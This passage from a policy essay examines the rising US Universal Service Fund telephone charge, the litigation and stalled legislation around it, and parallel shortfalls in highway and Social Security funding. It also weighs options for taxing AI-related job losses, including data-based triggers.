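| Quarter | Rate | Charge on $20 of interstate calls |
|---|---|---|
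| April–June 2016 | 17.9% | $3.58 |
| April–June 2023 | 29.0% | $5.80 |
| October–December 2025 | 38.1% | $7.62 |
| July–September 2026 | 38.8% | $7.76 |
| October–December 2026 | 42.0% | $8.40 |
| January–March 2027 (proposed) | 48.3% | $9.66 |

The Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026) finds that the fund's contribution rate rose from 2016 to 2025 mainly because the contribution base shrank, since spending stayed fairly stable. Over the decade, the base roughly halved and the rate roughly doubled.

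Phone companies' total revenue grew from 2015 to 2024, even as their telecommunications revenue fell. Telecommunications revenue dropped from $214 billion to $109 billion, while other revenue rose from $301 billion to $469 billion, according to the FCC's *Universal Service Monitoring Report* (2025). Telecommunications fell from 42 to 19 percent of the companies' revenue. The telecommunications figures include calls within a single state, which the Universal Service Fund charge doesn't cover. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has said that the revenue subject to the charge fell from a peak of about $80 billion a year in the 2000s to under $30 billion, according to The Well News' *FCC Asks Congress for Universal Service Fund Reform*.

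The FCC widened the base once, in 2006, when it began charging companies that carry phone calls over the internet. That added new payers, but the rate kept rising because people were also replacing calls with messages and video.

The decline is now faster. Phone companies expected $7.87 billion of chargeable revenue for the last quarter of 2025. USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026) lists $6.91 billion for the same quarter of 2026, a fall of 12 percent. The rate for early 2027 will be the third record high in a row.

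### Courts and a missing bill

The fund has also spent years in court over the claim that Congress had handed its taxing power to an agency. A federal appeals court ruled the arrangement unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld the fund in June 2025. The Court also rejected the claim that the FCC had unlawfully passed its own power to USAC, because the FCC made all the decisions and USAC only gave advice, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025).

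Sixteen months later the same appeals court ruled against the fund on different grounds. In the Fifth Circuit's *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), three judges held that the FCC had needed specific permission from Congress to set up USAC, and they cancelled the rate for the last quarter of 2025. On 30 November 2026 the FCC asked all 17 of the court's judges to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling could disrupt the fund as soon as it took effect, which was due the following week (Neenan 2026, *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*).

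Congress could settle the legal question and the funding problem in one law. The Congressional Research Service describes four ways to pay for the fund.

| Source of money | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband revenue | Many more people share the cost | Internet bills go up |
| Large online companies | They earn money from networks that others build | They say they already invest in networks, and their revenue may be unpredictable |
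| The annual federal budget | All taxpayers contribute, and the charge on phone bills ends | The programmes lose their protection from yearly budget fights |
| Sales of radio frequencies | No new tax | Sales take years and raise uneven amounts |

Adding broadband would lower the rate the most. A consultant's report for supporters of the idea estimated that it would cut the rate from 30 percent to about 4, according to Telecompetitor, a trade news site. At 4 percent, a household that spends $20 on interstate calls and $70 on broadband would pay $3.60 a month, less than half of what it pays now. A household that spends the same on broadband but makes no interstate calls would pay $2.80, up from nothing. Westling (2026), in *A Floppy-Disk Fund for a Broadband World*, objects that families earning $20,000 and $2 million would pay the same surcharge for the same service. That criticism is fair,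 but it also applies to the present charge on calls.

Congress has not chosen any of the four. A bill introduced in 2025 would charge broadband providers and the largest online companies. Senators Deb Fischer, a Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, re-formed a working group on the fund that June, and Fischer promised a draft for the summer of 2026. In October the group was still working toward one, according to the headline of *USF Working Group ‘Getting Closer and Closer’ to Discussion Draft* (Neenan, 2026). *Americans could face $100 hike in internet bills* (Miller, 2026) reports that in November Fox News obtained a draft that would add up to $100 to internet bills. Fischer declined to comment on "gossip" about a bill that had not been filed.

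If the $100 is a yearly charge, about 85 million connections would pay for the whole fund. The sum is modest, but there was a headline about it before the bill appeared.

### Three ways to cover the gap

The phone charge rises automatically when its base shrinks. Congress has covered the Highway Trust Fund's shortfall with general revenue since 2008. Social Security will have to cut pensions when its retirement fund runs out, unless Congress changes the law. The table estimates what each service's shortfall would mean under all three approaches. The phone figures compare the 2026 rate with the rate ten years earlier, and the pension figures are for the years just after 2032.

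| | Raise the rate | Use general revenue | Cut the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Service Fund | **38.8% instead of 17.9%** | $4.3 billion a year | 54% |
| Highway Trust Fund | 33 cents a gallon of petrol instead of 18.4 | **$32 billion a year** | About 40% for highways, more for transit |
| Social Security retirement fund | About 14% of taxable wages instead of 10.6% | **Over $300 billion a year** if Congress steps in | **22%** under present law |

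The entries in bold are what happens now, or, for Social Security, what the law requires and what Congress may do instead.

When the rate rises, the people who still use the old service pay the increase. Someone who makes the same interstate calls as in 2016 now pays more than twice as much towards rural networks, even if they can't afford to switch. The higher charge also gives other customers a reason to leave. Phone customers can leave much more easily than employers can avoid a payroll tax, since an internet call may be free.

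Covering the shortfall from general revenue spreads the cost over all taxpayers, including people who never drive. The federal government also runs a deficit, so part of the cost falls on future taxpayers. Meanwhile, a trucking company whose vehicles wear out the roads pays the same fuel tax rate as in 1993.

Automatic cuts would fall on pensioners, many of whom are too old to make up the loss by working. A 22 percent cut to an average pension of $22,500 would be $4,950 a year. Neither workers nor the companies that had replaced workers with AI would pay more than before.

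Funding shortfalls for smaller services have led to higher taxes, support from the general budget, and cuts. New York raised its payroll tax for transit, California supplemented its reduced fine revenue with money from the general budget, and the scholarships that depend on visa fees are shrinking.

### How legislators avoid the vote

All three outcomes let members of Congress put off deciding who should pay.

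Members of Congress never have to vote on the phone charge. Its rate has risen through several presidencies, and customers see it on a bill from their phone company. FCC officials sometimes limit the increases. For the third quarter of 2026, they used $125 million of unspent money to hold the rate at 38.8 percent, when the analyst Billy Jack Gregg had expected 42.3 percent. Broadband Breakfast reports that Gregg counts changes of this kind in nine of the previous thirteen quarters. Most of them reduced what the fund had to collect, by $632.4 million in all.

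When the highway fund runs short, members of Congress vote for road spending rather than for a tax. They have always rescued the fund before it had to cut its spending, and each rescue makes the next one easier to expect.

A funding shortfall doesn't affect pension payments until the reserves run out, and then the full effect comes at once. Senators elected in 2024 can finish their terms before Social Security's retirement fund is empty, but those elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033 and probably can't. Congress also waited until the reserves were gone before passing the 1983 reform.

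Harold Feld, a commentator on telecoms policy, said after the Supreme Court's decision that nobody had had the "political courage" to reform the phone charge, according to *All Eyes on Congress After FCC Subsidy's High Court Win*. That is part of the explanation, but the rules also let the FCC go above 20 percent without a vote of Congress. If it had needed one, legislators would have had to choose a new base for the charge, or new cuts, in about 2019.

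### Who opposes a new tax

A new tax usually has a few large payers who know what it would cost them. The people who would lose a service if nothing replaced the old tax are scattered, and many don't know they are at risk.

The argument over the phone charge is mostly about whether somebody else should pay. USTelecom, a trade group for phone and broadband companies, wants large technology companies to contribute to the fund, according to Neenan (2026), in *USTelecom Wants Broadband Permitting Reform, Big Tech USF Contribution in Next Congress*. INCOMPAS, another trade group, opposes charging online companies, arguing in *Universal Service Fund Reform* that this would delay reform, expand regulation and distort competition. Both groups say the present system needs to change. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the former Republican chair of the House committee responsible for the fund, wants its spending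 overhauled before anyone looks for new money, according to Hearn (2026), in *Prominent Republicans Continue to Question USF’s Future without Reforms*. Reform could also make AI companies and data centre operators contribute, according to Keith (2026), in *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook*.

A tax on AI would meet similar resistance. At the Casar bill's starting rate, a company with $50 billion of AI revenue would owe $1.5 billion a year. If it spent $50 million a year on lobbyists and they stopped the bill, it would still save $1.45 billion a year. The head of Anthropic has called a 3 percent tax reasonable, and OpenAI has called for new taxes without naming a rate. These statements have some value, because few industries volunteer to pay more. But phone companies also support universal service in principle, and the disagreement begins when someone proposes a rate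 and a list of payers.

The other side consists of people who might lose a job in 2031, a bus route in 2033 or help from a victims' fund after a crime that hasn't happened yet. They have no reason to organise now, and by the time they do, the old tax may already be gone.

Pensioners are better able than most to resist cuts because they know what they stand to lose, they vote, and they believe they have paid for their benefits. Roosevelt wanted payroll taxes because that belief would protect pensions. Within a year of a tax rise, French pensioners had recovered most of what they lost. A full 22 percent cut in American pensions is therefore unlikely to last long. But pensioners' belief that they have paid for their benefits also makes it harder to move pensions onto general revenue.

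Congress will probably protect pensions first, using general revenue if it has not agreed on another solution. That would leave less money for services whose users are harder to organise, such as transit, courts and retraining.

### Several deadlines in five years

The highway account is due to run out, and most of the fuel tax is due to expire, shortly before the 2028 presidential election. The retirement and hospital funds are expected to run out within months of the 2032 election.

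Covering the highway and pension shortfalls from general revenue in 2033 would take about $340 billion a year, even if AI had not reduced wages. That is nearly as much as the share fund in the Sanders bill would pay out.

The programmes would also compete for the same new taxes, such as a federal consumption tax, which could pay for pensions, hospital care, roads or a basic income. The fund that reaches its deadline first would have the best chance of getting the money, even if another service needs it more.

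Supporters of a new tax could also use the deadlines. Congress has to pass a law on roads by 2028 and one on pensions by 2032, and it could attach a broader tax base to either. Legislators often find it easier to change a tax inside a bill that must pass. But with only a few weeks left, they may choose the quickest fix, which is usually a transfer from general revenue.

### A tax for job losses that never come

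Congress could also act too early. There is still little sign that AI is destroying jobs on a large scale. If Congress taxed AI heavily and the losses never came, it would have needlessly discouraged a useful technology.

The size of that mistake depends on the rate. If American customers spent $500 billion a year on AI and didn't cut back, a 3 percent tax would raise $15 billion. One extra point of productivity growth a year would add an estimated $834 billion to federal revenue in 2036, so the tax would cost the Treasury as much as it raised if it slowed growth by just 0.02 points a year. A slowdown that small would be impossible to detect, and it may not happen at all, because AI is getting cheaper so fast that customers would hardly notice 3 percent. The danger of slowing growth is much greater at the 184 percent rate in the earlier example of a replaced worker.

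A tax and the programme it funds can also outlive their purpose. Westling points to Universal Service Fund payments meant to help rural phone companies through a change in how carriers pay one another, and thinks this temporary help now risks keeping old copper networks going. A job programme funded by a token tax would have its own staff, grant recipients and defenders in Congress, whether or not AI had caused much unemployment.

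Some new taxes do disappear, however, as Colombia's replacement profit tax did after four years.

The best argument for waiting is that governments will know more in two or three years. Waiting would do little harm if Congress could then act as quickly as Colombia did, but its handling of the phone charge suggests that it can't. The charge's base has been shrinking for two decades and everyone involved can see the rate, yet Congress still has no public draft of a replacement.

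Waiting also makes the eventual change more abrupt. If Social Security's retirement fund needs a payroll tax of about 14 percent by late 2032, Congress could add half a point a year from 2027. Each year, a worker earning $60,000 and their employer would together pay about $300 more than the year before. If Congress waited until the reserves ran out, their combined bill would rise by about $2,000 all at once. A higher payroll tax would be a poor response to AI, but any other tax could also be phased in.

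### Measures that work either way

One way through this uncertainty is to prefer measures that would be worth having whether or not AI takes many jobs.

| Measure | If AI replaces many workers | If it replaces few |
|---|---|---|
| Tax a larger share of high wages for Social Security | Raises less as wages disappear | Recovers up to about $112 billion a year |
| Replace part of the payroll tax with a consumption tax | Revenue holds up much better | Raises the same money, but retired savers pay more |
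| Buy shares in companies for a public fund | The shares should rise in value | The shares return less, but payroll taxes keep coming in |
| Charge electric fleets by the mile | Covers driverless cars | Covers cars with drivers |
| Tax business spending on AI at a high rate | Raises money and may slow layoffs | Penalises companies that replaced nobody |

Charging by the mile has the strongest case, because electric cars reduce fuel tax revenue whether a person or an AI is driving. Applying the payroll tax to more high wages is also sensible on present forecasts, but Social Security would still depend just as much on people having jobs. Replacing part of the payroll tax with a consumption tax does the most to prepare for large job losses. It would also reduce the cost of employing people from the start, so it would do some good even if the losses never came. Its main drawback is political,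 since pensioners would notice the higher prices before anyone noticed the benefit.

A high tax on business use of AI does worst on this test. It could still be right if job losses were sudden and severe, so there is an argument for designing the tax now but not collecting it yet.

### Triggers tied to data

Legislators can also pass a tax that starts or rises only when a published figure crosses a set line. The Casar bill uses unemployment as that figure, but the tax base would be closer to the problem.

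Congress could compare taxable wages each year with the Social Security Trustees' 2026 forecast and have a consumption tax start automatically if wages were more than 5 percent below the forecast for two years running. A 5 percent shortfall would cost Social Security about $66 billion a year, and a tax of a third of one percent on all consumption would replace that money. For a 10 percent shortfall, the tax would be two thirds of one percent.

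The brief job losses of 2020 would not have triggered the two-year rule, but the longer slump after 2007 might well have. A tax increase then would have been reasonable for the pension fund, which suffered lasting damage in that slump, but raising taxes in a recession can prolong it. Congress could delay the increase until employment was growing again and let the fund borrow in the meantime.

The phone charge is already a kind of trigger, but a poor model, because its rate rises as its base shrinks. A better rule would have moved the charge to broadband once the rate passed, say, 15 percent. The equivalent for payroll taxes would be to leave the rate alone and add money from taxes on consumption or profits.

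Later legislatures can weaken or repeal a trigger. FCC officials regularly adjust the phone rate, and the Casar bill would let the Treasury suspend its tax in an emergency. The United States also has no national consumption tax, so if a trigger imposed one, the government would have no forms, staff or registered businesses for collecting it. France avoided this problem by starting its levy on nearly all income at a low rate. An American consumption tax of half a percent would raise about $100 billion a year, and once businesses were used to reporting it, a trigger would only have to change the rate.
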